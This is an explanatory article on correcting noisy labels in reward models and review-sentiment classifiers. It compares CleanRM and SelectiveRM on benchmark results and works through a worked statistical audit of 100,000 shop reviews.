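| Training | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels, no correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Corrected loss, one error rate for all texts | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
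| TrainRef, the best rival method | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Rates for individual texts clearly helped, although the comparison in the second row also forced μ and ν to be equal. A version with one μ and one ν might have done better. CleanRM had the lowest squared error on all three collections, but several other methods had a lower average absolute error. The comparison didn't include a model trained on the clean 5% alone, which is the first thing a team with clean labels would try.

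The clean set could be smaller than 5%. On UltraFeedback, the gains levelled off at about three-fifths of the clean labels. With only a fifth of them, CleanRM's R² on UltraFeedback stayed above 0.47 in tests with flip rates of up to 20%.

Policies trained with the better rewards also gave safer answers, according to a language model that judged them. The team trained two language models against reward models learned from PKU-SafeRLHF, then gave them prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. With CleanRM, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers judged safe rose from 66.5% to 79.4% on one benchmark, from 28.7% to 51.5% on a second and from 59.5% to 75.0% on a third. The gains for a Llama model were 11 to 18 percentage points. The judge counted refusals as safe, so a policy that refused everything would have scored 100%. These tests also don't show whether the policies remained helpful with harmless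 requests.

Five months earlier, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had proposed SelectiveRM, which needs no clean labels. It pairs recorded labels with the reward model's predictions for similar texts, but leaves out the pairs that fit worst. If confident learning estimates that 10% of labels are wrong, SelectiveRM matches only 90% of the data. A five-star label on a complaint fits poorly when similar complaints have one star, so the model learns little or nothing from it.

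With 20% of labels flipped in each direction, SelectiveRM raised R² from 0.087 to 0.308 on HelpSteer and from 0.642 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF. It did slightly worse than TrainRef in the later CleanRM tests. Its effect on policies was also smaller, with gains of about 2 to 5 percentage points for one model and 1 to 4 for another.

SelectiveRM depends on similar texts mostly having correct labels, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that systematic errors could make it fail. If 60% of complaints about late parcels have good ratings, the correct labels are in the minority, and SelectiveRM may discard them. CleanRM could in principle handle this case if its clean set contains such complaints.

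Both papers trained on scores from annotators or GPT-4 with noise added, not on user ratings with their original errors. SelectiveRM also screened other datasets for errors but didn't train on them. One was SHP, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments. Confident learning flagged 48% of SHP's labels, compared with 3.6% of HelpSteer's. Some of those votes may have been careless, but SHP records which of two comments people preferred, so a good comment that lost to a better one looks mislabelled when it is screened alone.

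### Reweighting for missing reviewers

Correcting labels doesn't add the opinions of buyers who never posted a review. Reweighting by rating, as in the kettle example, needs either posting rates or the share of all buyers who would give each rating. The team can estimate those shares by asking a random sample of buyers for a rating and a few sentences, and by reminding those who don't reply. The sentences are as useful as the ratings because they show whether buyers who don't post write differently from reviewers who give the same score.

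If a model is meant for other texts, such as survey answers, the reviews used to train it need weights based on their wording. The team can train a classifier to distinguish survey answers from reviews, then weight each review by the odds that it is a survey answer, adjusted for the sizes of the two collections. This requires no sentiment labels, but it assumes that a given text should have the same label in both collections. Weighting also can't make up for text that is missing from the reviews. If customers write "n/a, never used it" in surveys but never in reviews, no weighting will help the model classify it, and labelling a few hundred survey answers would help more.

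### An audit of 100,000 reviews

Suppose a shop has 80,000 reviews with four or five stars, 12,000 with one or two, and 8,000 with three, which it plans to drop from training. It wants to know how many of the other 92,000 labels are wrong. For n blind relabels and an error rate p, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

| Reviews relabelled | Margin if 5% of labels are wrong |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±4.3 points |
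| 500 | ±1.9 |
| 1,000 | ±1.4 |
| 2,000 | ±1.0 |
| 8,000 | ±0.5 |

With 100 relabels, the shop could hardly tell a 1% error rate from a 9% one. Two thousand is a reasonable choice, because halving the margin of error would take 6,000 more. At three reviews a minute, two readers would need about 22 hours in total to each read all 2,000. A shop with a million reviews would need a sample of nearly the same size.

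A simple random draw of 2,000 reviews would include only about 260 low-rated ones, so the shop draws 500 low-rated and 1,500 high-rated reviews instead. For simplicity, suppose readers find none of the texts unclear.

| Recorded label | Reviews | Relabelled | Readers disagree | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 80,000 | 1,500 | 45 (3%) | 2,400 |
| negative | 12,000 | 500 | 25 (5%) | 600 |

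About 3.3% of the labels are wrong, give or take 0.8 points. There are 2,400 + 11,400 = 13,800 truly negative texts, so ν is about 17%, and μ is about 0.8%. The estimate of ν is much less certain, with a range of roughly 13% to 21%, because small changes in the 3% figure have a large effect on it.

Readers' mistakes matter as much as sample size. If the readers' final verdicts are wrong 1% of the time, independently of the stars, their mistakes cause about a third of the disagreements on positive labels, and ν falls to 12%. A second group of readers should therefore repeat part of the audit. If the two groups make mistakes independently and disagree on 2% of texts, each group is wrong on about 1%.

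The shop should also read the errors before correcting them. Suppose 27 of the 45 complaints with good ratings are about late parcels, which implies about 1,440 such complaints in the whole collection. A search finds 2,500 highly rated reviews that mention delivery, and two readers can relabel them in about 28 hours between them. If the search finds every such complaint, relabelling lowers ν from 17% to 7%. The corrected cut-off would then be only 0.53 instead of 0.50, so correcting the loss might not be worth the trouble.

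To test whether the relabelling helped, the shop has readers label 1,000 fresh reviews, including some with three stars, and compares the old and new classifiers against those labels. If the classifiers disagree on 40 reviews and the new one matches the readers on 28 of them, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. Chance could easily produce a split of 22 to 18, so that result wouldn't justify switching.
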